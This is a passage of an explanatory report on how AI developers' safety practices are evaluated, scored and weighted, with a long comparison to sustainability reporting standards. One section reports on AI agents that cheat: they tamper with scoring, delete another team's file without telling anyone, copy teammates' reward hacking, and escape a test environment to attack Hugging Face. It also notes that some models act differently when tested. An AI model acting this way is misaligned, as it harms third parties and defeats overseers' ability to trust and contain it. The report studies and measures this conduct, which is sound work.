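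Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out what a model can do. They may try many prompts, show the model worked examples or train it further so that it stops refusing. If they make little effort, a low score may reflect their methods rather than the model's limits. Some models behave differently when they are being tested.

Test conditions can also affect scores. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* describes an OpenAI evaluation meant to show a model's maximum hacking ability. It ran without the filters used in OpenAI's products and with restricted network access. Another developer that kept its filters on or allowed full internet access could get a different score for an equally capable model.

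Computing power can change a score just as much because it pays for more attempts. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a task each time it tries, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is:

```
1 − (1 − 0.10)^20 = 1 − 0.12 = 0.88
```

For the same model on the same task, one developer could correctly report a 10% success rate per attempt and another an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. Which number matters more depends on whether an attacker could try 20 times and recognise the successful attempt.

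Readers also need something to compare a score with. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's results on chemical and biological tests only with those of earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The original report showed that the model had improved, but not that it had reached expert level. The comparison with experts is imperfect because they took a harder version of one test than the model did.

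Uplift studies measure how much better people do at a task with a model than without it, for example when they have only a search engine. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that uplift is the right measure of harmful capability but finds that existing studies, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, have too few participants, lack control groups or use inconsistent methods.

Even with good studies, "uplift" could mean either a gain in percentage points or a ratio of success rates. Suppose a model raises novices' success rate from 20% to 30% on one task and from 2% to 6% on another. The first gain is larger in percentage points (10 against 4), but the second is larger as a ratio (3 times against 1.5 times). Some developers have based promises on uplift without specifying which they mean. Stelling and colleagues gave one safety framework only 25% for its numerical thresholds,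 partly because the developer promised action when a model gives "material uplift" but never defined how much uplift is material.

### The STREAM reporting standard

If developers described these choices, readers could at least tell which results they can compare. To make this possible, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting evaluations, developed with advice from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The first version of STREAM covers benchmarks for chemical and biological risks, but not uplift studies or red-teaming.

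STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | What a developer should report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Which danger the test concerns, what score would be worrying, and a sample question |
| Construction and scoring | The number and type of questions, who or what graded the answers, and how reliably |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the effort to draw out its abilities |
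| Performance | Average or best scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How people or another suitable comparison did on the test, or why a human comparison would not work |
| Interpretation | What the developer concluded, what would have changed its mind, and any notable disagreement |

A scorer gives one point for each criterion that a report satisfies and half a point for partial compliance. McCaslin and colleagues ask specific questions, such as whether someone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than vague ones, such as whether a report describes how a test was developed. Five people used a draft of the criteria to score two published reports, and the researchers clarified the wording after seeing where the scores differed.

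The standard also covers what a developer should decide before testing. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' sample answers, an imaginary developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score would call for more tests but would not prove that the model has those skills. Setting the threshold beforehand stops the developer from choosing a convenient one after seeing the result.

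Developers get credit only for information in the model report itself. For example, a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper doesn't count. The exception is hazardous details, which developers can leave out without losing points if they give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and the report includes that body's statement about them.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate STREAM. At least one report fully met eight of the 23 criteria, and at least one partly met another eight. No report met the remaining seven, which included giving a sample question and describing elicitation in full. The companies could therefore improve a good deal by copying one another. For instance, Google DeepMind gave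 the uncertainty of its virology scores but no human baseline, while the other two gave a human baseline but not the uncertainty.

Quality also varied within a single report. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of o3 and 8 of 22 for another. A single grade for OpenAI's reporting would have hidden this difference.

STREAM measures only how well a developer reports its tests. A developer could score well after running a badly designed test, as long as it described the test clearly enough for others to see the flaws. Using STREAM points to measure safety in a scorecard would be a mistake, and McCaslin and colleagues explicitly warn against it.

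The planned update to the standard does not seem to have appeared by December 2026. Newer documents cover related topics, including a guide to good practice in evaluation from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes. The guide does not cover red-teaming or how to interpret results, and it refers readers elsewhere for the particular problems of testing AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps).

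### Checking whether scorers agree

A clear definition should lead two people who look at the same evidence to the same score. Having them score independently and counting how often they agree is the obvious check, but it can make a definition look clearer than it is, because they would sometimes agree by luck. If nearly every developer deserves a "yes", two careless scorers who write "yes" almost every time will agree almost every time.

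Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two scorers each decide whether 20 developers have published a safety framework:

| | Second scorer: yes | Second scorer: no |
|---|---|---|
| **First scorer: yes** | 17 | 1 |
| **First scorer: no** | 1 | 1 |

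The two raters agree on 18 of 20 developers, or 90%. Each says "yes" 90% of the time, so by chance they would both say "yes" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both say "no" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance agreement is 82%, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

Suppose they again agree on 18 developers, but this time both answer "yes" for nine and "no" for the other nine, and each says "yes" to ten developers overall. Chance agreement falls to 50% and kappa rises to 0.80. Raw agreement is 90% in both cases, but the second is much better evidence that the scorers can tell the developers apart.

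In the White House study, two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of 16 companies and 30 indicators. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, which Wang and colleagues call "substantial agreement". They don't give a kappa, but it is possible to estimate one. About 53% of the final scores were ones. If each scorer had given ones at that rate, chance agreement would have been about 50%:

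```
chance agreement = 0.53 × 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.47 = 0.50
kappa            = (0.756 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.51
```

An agreement score of 0.51 is moderate by a common rule of thumb, which puts substantial agreement at about 0.61 and above. The researchers disagreed on 117 scores, which they settled by discussion, and they attribute many of the disagreements to the vague wording of the commitments. On average, they disagreed on about seven indicators per company, while only one indicator separates first-placed OpenAI from second-placed Anthropic. The study therefore gives little reason to think that OpenAI kept its promises better than Anthropic did.

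A scorecard should publish kappa for each indicator, calculated before the scorers discuss their differences. A low kappa is a sign that the indicator's definition needs work, though a high one doesn't make the indicator good, since two scorers can agree perfectly on something unimportant.

### Did companies keep their White House promises?

Wang and colleagues made the first comprehensive attempt to measure whether companies had followed through on the White House commitments. They collected evidence up to the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). The average was 53%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff, while the first signatories had 17 months to act and publish.

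The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the promises fitted the first group's business practices better. For example, some of the later signatories largely did not develop models, so a promise to guard model weights suited them poorly. The first group's two extra months can hardly explain the gap.

Companies scored lowest on protecting those weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on all three indicators, which cover cybersecurity, insider threats and limits on staff access. The paper gives the average as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The higher figure can't be right, because no company earned more than two of the three points, so the five that scored above zero earned at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 21%.

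Some of the eleven may have protected their weights while keeping the details secret. But at least one company met each of the three indicators, so some disclosure is possible. The second-weakest area, at 34%, was rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Secrecy is a less convincing excuse here because a reward scheme works only if outsiders know about it.

Some indicators were so easy to meet that they revealed little. Every company got a point for reporting what its models can do, which also serves as advertising. Every company also got a point for joining a forum for sharing information, because all of them belonged to a consortium set up by the US government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for actually sharing information with the government, which they did through agreements that let officials test their models.

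Other indicators were too vague to score consistently. For the companies' promise to protect children, Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step. Meta earned the point by working with child protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse.

The study also can't show whether the promises changed what companies did. A company that already tested its models in June 2023 would get the same points as one that started testing because of its pledge. To tell them apart, a rater would need a record of each company's practices before it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report after six months on what they have done about each commitment, and make clear what they changed.

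### Testing the models directly

Raters who test models themselves do not have to rely on developers' accounts. Two groups launched scorecards of this kind on December 1, 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 benchmarks, including one that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score on that benchmark is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

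Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes what counts as cheating: tampering with the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. One agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using and didn't report it. The cheating benchmark covers 20 models, including these eight:

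| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The large differences are convincing, but the small ones may not be. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 (the range of values reasonably consistent with the test) runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Google DeepMind's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a company average would misrepresent nearly all of them. The ranking also changes with the hazard, and Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions that attackers hide in the material an agent reads.

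Cheating rates from different testers are not interchangeable. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. The institute uses another AI model to find such cases, and treats its figures as lower bounds because that model may miss some. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that software can reliably detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count more reliable, but only for the planted loopholes.

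A low rate for a single agent may also be a poor predictor of how the same model behaves in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with more than 20,000 agents, in which agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

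The danger also exists outside experiments. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to game the benchmark's scoring system.

The second scorecard, from Artificial Analysis, combines five evaluations of how models respond to requests. It measures how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones on similar subjects, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Refusing harmful requests counts for more than answering harmless ones. The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out matters of judgement such as bias and manipulation.

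Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's own service, including any filters. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on its own machines without such filters. This is realistic, because a criminal who downloads a model can leave the filters out. But a closed model may score better because of its filters, even if the underlying model is no more likely to refuse.

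Neither scorecard measures whether a developer keeps its commitments. Gray Swan measures how often a particular model cheats in 25 scenarios, and Artificial Analysis measures how reliably a model refuses certain requests. Those results could reveal that a developer's claims about a model are wrong, but they don't cover how well the developer protects its weights, whether it would delay a dangerous release, or how it uses unreleased models. The White House study covers promises about some of these practices but not how the models behave. A customer choosing a model for a task should therefore give more weight to the direct tests, while a regulator checking a specific promise needs evidence about the developer's conduct.

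### Effort and effect

A well-defined indicator can measure how much a developer did without measuring what readers want to know, which is how much difference it made. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on November 30, 2026, that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first main stage of training a model. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days.

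The estimated effect is 5% to 7% of the six-week (42-day) delay. It may be this small partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. Recording "six weeks" on a scorecard could make the delay look about fifteen times as consequential as the forecasters think it is, while recording "two days" would understate what Anthropic gave up.

The two figures also rest on different kinds of evidence. Anthropic could prove the length of the delay by showing an auditor its original schedule and its computing records. Without the schedule, outsiders can't tell a deliberate delay from a project that was running late anyway. Estimating the postponement requires a forecast of what would have happened without the delay, and another group with different assumptions could reach a different number. A scorecard should therefore list the delay as a fact and the postponement as an estimate,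 and name the forecaster.

The estimate also covers only one possible benefit. Amodei's stated aim was better security and alignment, and if Anthropic used the time to fix a weakness that would have let someone steal the model's weights, the delay could be worth far more than 2 or 3 days. To judge that, a rater would need to know what Anthropic finished during those six weeks. Similarly, Alder's 90 days of outside testing show that it made an effort, but a rater would also have to record what the testers found and what Alder changed as a result.

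## Weighting: whether and how to combine indicators into one score

Raters who define and measure every indicator the same way can still publish different rankings, because most then combine the indicators into a composite score (a single number or grade), and they may do so by different methods. They have to put the indicators on a common scale (normalisation), decide how much each one counts (weighting) and choose a formula for combining them (the aggregation rule).

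### Putting indicators on one scale

A rater can't add days of outside testing to a count of incidents. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes nine ways to normalise such figures. A common one, min-max, gives the lowest figure 0 and the highest 100:

```
score = 100 × (days − lowest) / (highest − lowest)
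```

Suppose four developers give outside testers 5, 10, 15 and 105 days with a model, and scores run evenly from 0 for the fewest days to 100 for the most. The developer offering 10 days scores 5. If the most generous developer cuts its 105 days to 25 the next year, the developer still offering 10 days scores 25. Ranking the developers avoids this jump but treats the gap between 15 and 105 days the same as the gap between 10 and 15. A fixed target, such as full marks for 20 days, gives 10 days a score of 50 in both years. The choice of 20 has to be justified, but with so few developers, a fixed target is safer than letting one unusual company set the scale.

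Assigning numbers to verbal ratings involves similar choices. On Stelling and colleagues' scale, a framework gains 15 points by moving from barely acknowledging a criterion (10%) to addressing it partially (25%). It gains another 25 by moving from there to addressing it moderately (50%), although nobody has shown that the second improvement is worth more.

### What a weight means

The OECD handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements", whatever method produces them. This includes equal weights, which can be applied to domains or to indicators, with different results. The Future of Life Institute weights its six domains equally, at 17% each. If it instead weighted its 37 indicators equally, information sharing would count for 27% and safety frameworks for 11%.

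Overlapping indicators can also shift the weights. The institute gives credit in one domain for the Seoul commitments, which include publishing a safety framework, and grades the framework itself in another, so the framework is partly counted twice.

In a weighted average, the weights determine how large a gain on one indicator offsets a loss on another. If security has a weight of 0.4 and whistleblowing 0.1, a developer that loses 10 points on security can make up for it by gaining 40 on whistleblowing. A rater may have meant only that security is four times as important, but the weights also imply that this trade is harmless.

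One way to choose weights is to give experts a budget of points to spread across the indicators. According to the OECD handbook, this works for at most 10 to 12 indicators, so experts could manage the nine items of the common core but not SaferAI's 65 criteria. Other raters give less weight to indicators with poor data. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, score 135 countries and give civil society's involvement only 10% of the total, a share they hope to raise as the data improve. Doing the same for AI developers would be a mistake. Outsiders can see very little of how a company protects its model weights, so one of the most important items on the list would count for less.

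### When an average hides a failure

Three invented developers have scores from 0 to 100 in three equally weighted areas:

| Developer | Testing | Governance | Security | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 90 | 10 | 63.3 | 43.3 | 10 |
| Y | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60 |
| Z | 80 | 50 | 45 | 58.3 | 56.5 | 45 |

The geometric mean multiplies the scores and, for three of them, takes the cube root:

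```
X: (90 × 90 × 10)^(1/3) = 43.3
```

X ranks first by the average but last by both the geometric mean and the minimum. A reader who saw only its average of 63.3 would not suspect that its security was close to worthless. In a milder case from the institute's index, Anthropic's overall C+ includes a D+ for existential safety.

The rules also reward different improvements. Raising X's security score from 10 to 20 adds 3.3 points to its average and 11.2 to its geometric mean. Raising its testing score from 90 to 100 also adds 3.3 points to the average, but only 1.5 to the geometric mean. A developer that wants a higher average can therefore work on whichever score is easiest to raise.

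The right rule for combining indicators depends on whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Erhart (2022), in *Take it with a pinch of salt*, points out that ESG raters usually take averages, which assume that it can, and contrasts this with needs like oxygen and water, where more of one can't replace the other. Security and usage filters are more like oxygen and water, since a thief who steals a model can run it without the filters. Other practices can substitute for each other, and on such criteria Stelling and colleagues take the higher of two scores. For example, they give a framework full marks for evaluation if it provides for rigorous tests by outsiders, even if the developer's own tests are weak.

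The stricter rules have their own problems. If the institute graded each company by its worst domain, six of the nine would get an F, and Meta would look no better than Mistral. A single measurement error could also decide a company's grade. The geometric mean falls to zero if any score is zero, and on many scorecards a zero may only mean that the company published nothing. When Adeleke and colleagues tested a geometric mean on their index, they handled this by adding 50 to every score before taking the mean and subtracting 50 afterward. Doing the same for X raises its geometric mean from 43.3 to 55.6, which removes most of the penalty that a rater would use the geometric mean to impose.

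### Testing a ranking with other weights

In a sensitivity analysis, a rater recalculates the results with other reasonable choices and looks for changes. SaferAI's equal weights put Anthropic one point ahead of OpenAI, and Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. Counting one dimension twice reverses each pair:

```
Risk treatment counted twice:
Google DeepMind   (22 + 21 + 2×27 + 11) / 5 = 21.6
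Meta              (23 + 27 + 2×20 + 15) / 5 = 21.0

Risk identification counted twice:
OpenAI            (2×32 + 28 + 38 + 35) / 5 = 33.0
Anthropic         (2×26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 5 = 32.6
```

Smaller changes in the weights would also alter the ranking. Google DeepMind overtakes Meta once risk treatment counts for more than about 34% of the total instead of 25%, and OpenAI overtakes Anthropic once risk identification passes about 36%. Even with equal weights, OpenAI leads Anthropic on the geometric mean (33.0 to 32.4) and on the minimum (28 to 21). Rounding in the published scores could erase most of these margins, so each pair is best treated as tied.

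Weights caused only 6% of the divergence between ESG ratings, but that figure measures disagreement between raters, not the effect of weights on the order of companies. Weights change the order of two companies only if their strengths differ and their totals are close. A company that scores 60 in every area gets 60 under any weights. Counting risk treatment twice moves Google DeepMind up by about 1.4 points and Meta down by about 0.3. Shifts of this size can close a one-point gap, but not the 26-point gap between Anthropic and Cohere. Six of the twelve developers score between 16% and 21%, so small shifts can reorder the middle of the list.

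Erhart found a similar pattern by recalculating ESG scores 4,000 times with different weights, aggregation rules and raters. The choice of rater, Sustainalytics or Refinitiv, mattered most. Changing the weights by up to a quarter moved middling scores by about 7 or 8 points, and letting the weights vary from zero to double moved those scores by about 15. Erhart concludes that a difference of 5 to 10 points between two middling companies means little.

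Some rankings are less sensitive to the choice of weights. *StoreBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents run an online shop, recalculated its results for seven models with three sets of weights, and only the fifth and sixth models swapped places. By contrast, when *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) re-ranked countries on a well-known AI index without fixing the weights in advance, the order differed markedly from the published one.

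### Fixed weights or reviewers' discretion

SaferAI publishes its weights and scores, so anyone can repeat the calculations above. That isn't possible within a domain of the institute's index, because each reviewer decides how much each indicator matters and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. If a company's grade falls, readers can't tell whether its conduct got worse or the reviewers changed their priorities. The panel also gained a member for the summer edition. The institute acknowledges an "inherent tension" between experts' discretion and consistency.

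Still, reviewers with discretion can catch things that a formula misses. The institute recommended that OpenAI remove its leadership's power to override its Safety Advisory Group. A fixed formula might deduct a few points on one criterion for that power, but a reviewer can decide that it weakens every other promise in the document, which may be closer to the truth.

A scorecard could keep much of the benefit of both a formula and reviewers' judgment. The reviewers would agree on weights and publish them before seeing the evidence, and the formula would produce a provisional grade. A reviewer could change that grade only by giving a written reason, and the scorecard would print both grades. Keeping the weights fixed between editions makes trends easier to read, but a rater will sometimes have to change them to reflect new priorities. It could then recalculate the previous edition's grades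 with the new weights.

### One grade or a table of results

The OECD handbook describes a long dispute between "aggregators" and "non-aggregators". Aggregators think a summary number can capture something real and that it gets the attention of journalists and, through them, policymakers. Non-aggregators would choose a good set of indicators and not combine them, because they consider the weights arbitrary.

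Supporters of a combined score are right that it attracts attention. eWEEK put the institute's top grade of C+ in its headline, which could not have fit all 54 domain grades. A single grade is also easy to remember and hard for a company to explain away, whereas a table with 37 rows lets every company find a row in which it leads.

A table, on the other hand, lets readers decide for themselves how much whistleblowing matters relative to security. It also shows a company what to fix, and it suits regulators and customers, who usually have a question about one row. Scores can draw attention away from this information even when a rater doesn't intend it. In a comment on *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, a reader asked why AI Lab Watch's website gave so much more prominence to the numbers than to the information behind them.

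A table also involves value judgements. Somebody chose the rows, and a reader who counts good and bad marks gives every row the same weight. If a rater publishes no total, a journalist may well calculate one this way. It is better to make the table the main result and publish a grade beside it, with the formula. For example, *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a proposed benchmark for the governance of robots and other AI systems that act in the physical world, reports each dimension next to the composite score. It also advises testing at least three sets of weights and flagging any change in rank.

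### Minimum requirements, ranges and readers' own weights

A minimum requirement limits how far high scores in some areas can offset low scores in others. Under the EU's rules on sustainable finance, an activity counts as sustainable only if it contributes to at least one of six environmental objectives and does no significant harm to any of them. Raters could similarly withhold a good grade from any developer that scores below 40 in an essential area. Y and Z would still qualify, but X would not, however high its other scores. Choosing the minimum is difficult. If it were 20% in each of SaferAI's dimensions, only Anthropic and OpenAI would pass, Anthropic by a single point. Minimums therefore work best for facts that raters can establish with confidence, such as whether outsiders tested a model before its release.

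Raters can also replace a single rank with a range. Counting each of SaferAI's dimensions twice in turn, and including the original equal weights, gives five rankings. Magic, Naver and Cohere take the last three places in all of them. The other nine developers rank as follows:

| Developer | Range of ranks |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1–2 |
| OpenAI | 1–2 |
| G42 | 3 |
| Meta | 4–5 |
| Google DeepMind | 4–7 |
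| Microsoft | 5–8 |
| Amazon | 6–7 |
| xAI | 6–9 |
| NVIDIA | 8–9 |

These ranges reflect only the choice of weights. Errors in the scores themselves would widen them.

Adeleke and colleagues publish such ranges for countries. Norway comes first in every version they report, while China ranks 42nd but could be anywhere from 40th to 72nd. They left the geometric mean out of these ranges because their index uses averages, although it was among the choices that changed the ranks most. A reader who doubts that good policies can make up for missing ones therefore has reason to think the true ranges are wider.

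Finally, a website could let readers set the weights themselves. A customer worried about stolen models could raise the weight on security, and someone else could add the section on military use. Most visitors would probably keep the default weights, so the rater would still have to justify those. Developers could also advertise their scores under whichever weights made them look best.

The website could guard against this by marking the comparisons that no weights can change. For example, OpenAI scores higher than Meta and eight other developers in all four of SaferAI's dimensions, so no set of weights could put any of those nine ahead of it. Only Anthropic and G42 could rank ahead of OpenAI, because each scores higher than it in at least one dimension.

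## How sustainability reporting standards converged, and where they did not

Readers who choose their own weights still need figures that mean the same thing for every company. Companies' sustainability reports lacked such figures long before AI developers began publishing safety frameworks. Disclosure standards, which set out what to report and how, have partly solved this problem, and most of the competing standards have merged or moved closer together since the late 1990s. ESG ratings have not converged in the same way, and Christensen and colleagues found that raters' disagreement grew between 2004 and 2016, while companies were disclosing more.

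### From many schemes to one board

Six schemes did most to shape today's sustainability reports. The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), founded in 2021, has taken over the work of three of them.

| Scheme | Began | What companies report under it | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) | 1997 | Their effects on the economy, the environment and people | Independent |
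| Greenhouse Gas Protocol | 1998 | Emissions, counted by a common method | Independent |
| CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project | 2000 | Answers to a questionnaire, mainly on climate, water and forests | Independent, but bases its climate questions on an ISSB standard |
| Climate Disclosure Standards Board | 2007 | Climate information for annual reports | Part of the ISSB's parent body since 2022 |
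| Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) | 2011 | Figures that matter to investors in each industry | Part of the ISSB's parent body since 2022 |
| Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) | 2015 | Climate risks to the company | Disbanded in 2023; the ISSB continues its work |

For years companies could follow one of these schemes, several, or none. Among the S&P 500 companies that reported ESG information in 2020, 59% followed the GRI, 45% used or mentioned SASB, and 23% used or mentioned the TCFD, according to a count cited in *ESG Reporting Divergence* (Cheng, Lou and Yang, 2023). Even close competitors reported different things. In 2020 the chipmaker AMD disclosed its renewable energy use and staff turnover but not its water consumption or staff training, while Intel did the reverse.

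Investors were among the first to push for more comparable reporting. In a 2017 survey of 1,588 portfolio managers and analysts, half said that poor comparability between companies limited their use of environmental, social and governance (ESG) information. Financial regulators, meanwhile, worried that hidden climate risks could destabilise markets. The Financial Stability Board, through which central banks and finance ministries coordinate, therefore set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD). Its 2017 recommendations organised climate reports under four headings (governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets) but left companies a lot of freedom over the figures.

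Mergers then settled who would write the standards for investors. The IFRS Foundation, which oversees the accounting standards that most countries require listed companies to use, created the ISSB in 2021 (ESG Today, *IFRS Foundation Approves 5-Year Operating and Financing Plan for ISSB*). In 2022 the foundation took over the Climate Disclosure Standards Board and the organisation that owned the SASB standards. The GRI, which writes standards for the public as well as investors, stayed separate.

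The ISSB issued its first two standards in June 2023. IFRS S1 requires a company to report the sustainability risks and opportunities that could affect its finances. IFRS S2 adds climate disclosures, including greenhouse gas emissions and a scenario analysis, which examines how the business would cope with different climate futures.

For topics other than climate, S1 refers companies to the SASB standards. A company must consider these standards but may decide that some of their topics and metrics don't apply to it, according to *International Accounting Standards Board and International Sustainability Standards Board Technical Update* (Esterer, McGeachin and colleagues, 2026). Two companies in the same industry can therefore comply with S1 but report different items.

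The ISSB cannot require anyone to use its standards, so securities regulators pushed for adoption next. Their international body, IOSCO, endorsed S1 and S2 soon after publication and asked its 130 member jurisdictions to adopt them. Those members regulate more than 95% of the world's financial markets, according to Linklaters' *Countries adopting ISSB standards*. TriplePundit's *Support for Global Sustainability Reporting Standards is Growing* (2026) attributes the uptake since then partly to the IFRS Foundation's credibility with investors and partly to the ISSB's decision to build on schemes companies already used. Governments could also adopt the standards without appearing to side with the United States or the EU.

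Companies' reports seem to be converging. *Global sustainability reporting edges towards uniform standards, study finds* (Umesh, 2026) describes research in which many large companies were moving towards the ISSB and EU standards. But this convergence has not settled what counts as good performance, so raters can still grade the same emissions figure differently. The ISSB left that judgement to readers, which probably made it easier to agree on the disclosures.

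### Greenhouse gases, the best case

Companies' sustainability reports come closest to being comparable on greenhouse gas emissions, largely because of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. Two non-profit groups, the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, published the protocol's first corporate standard in 2001. IFRS S2, a climate disclosure standard, normally requires companies to measure their emissions by the protocol's method.

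The method starts with a common unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. Over 100 years, a tonne of methane warms the planet about 28 times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. A company that emits 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide and 10 tonnes of methane would therefore report:

```
1,000 × 1 + 10 × 28 = 1,280 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent
```

Methane's factor of 28 is calculated over 100 years. Over 20 years the factor is about 80, which would bring the total to 1,800 tonnes. Neither period is the scientifically correct one, but the figures are comparable because companies use the same period.

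The protocol also sorts emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources a company owns or controls, such as its boilers and vehicles. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions in its value chain, from suppliers' factories to customers' use of its products. A power station's Scope 1 emissions are also part of its customers' Scope 2, so keeping the scopes separate lets readers add up companies' emissions without counting the same tonnes more than once.

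Companies' reports are harder to compare when each company can choose which operations to include. Suppose a company operates a plant that emits 100,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, but a partner owns most of it and controls its finances. The company reports all 100,000 tonnes if it counts everything it operates, but none if it counts only what it controls financially. The EU's revised standards allow either approach, according to S&P Global's *Where does the world stand on ISSB adoption?* (2026).

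Scope 2 has a similar problem. A factory that uses 50,000 megawatt-hours from a grid emitting 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour would report 20,000 tonnes. If it buys renewable energy certificates for all of this electricity, it can also report zero. The first figure is based on the local grid and the second on the factory's contracts, so a reader has to know which one a company is quoting.

Scope 3 is the least reliable because most of the emissions happen at other companies. Many companies estimate them by multiplying what they spend by an industry average. Suppose a manufacturer buys $1 million of steel, and the average is 1.5 kilograms of emissions per dollar. It then switches to a supplier whose steel causes half the emissions but costs 10% more:

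```
before: $1,000,000 × 1.5 kg = 1,500 tonnes
after:  $1,100,000 × 1.5 kg = 1,650 tonnes
```

The manufacturer's reported emissions rise by 10% even though its actual emissions have halved. Data from the suppliers themselves would fix this, but a large company may have thousands of suppliers, many of which don't measure their emissions. In a May 2023 draft, Cheng and colleagues note that AMD and Intel both reported emissions for all three scopes in 2020 but probably measured and estimated them differently.

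### Risk to the company or harm to others

The mergers left one dispute unresolved, over which kind of materiality should decide what goes into a report. The ISSB uses financial materiality, the GRI uses impact materiality, and the EU requires both, known as double materiality.

If a factory pollutes a river but is unlikely to face fines or lawsuits, a GRI or EU report should cover the pollution, while an ISSB report could leave it out. Once a court orders the factory to pay for a large clean-up, all three reports should cover the pollution. They can then use the same figure for the amount, because the standards differ over what to include, which has little effect on how to measure it.

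The ISSB and the GRI agreed in 2022 to coordinate their work and in 2024 to align the disclosures they have in common. In May 2026 they extended this alignment to nature, workers and industry-specific standards. A company that uses both should have less duplicate work, but each body keeps its own test of what belongs in a report.

The EU has found it harder to combine the two. In April 2026, regulators suggested letting companies meet the EU and ISSB requirements in one report, as long as information about impacts didn't obscure what investors needed. According to TriplePundit, the main French employers' federation, the French Banking Federation and others feared that financial topics would get more weight, and regulators dropped the plan within weeks. Some technical differences also remain. S2 requires a scenario analysis, which the revised EU standards do not. Esterer and colleagues point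 out that the EU also allows some exemptions that the ISSB doesn't, so a company that uses them can't comply with both. China is trying another combination, basing its standards on the ISSB's but adding double materiality.

TriplePundit argues that the two kinds of materiality are less separate than the dispute suggests, because a company's impacts often become financial risks over time, as climate change has. This is a reasonable argument for damage that builds up over decades, because governments and courts have time to make companies pay for it. It applies less well to a sudden catastrophe involving an AI model, which might not cost the developer anything until after it happened.

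### Adoption and retreat in 2026

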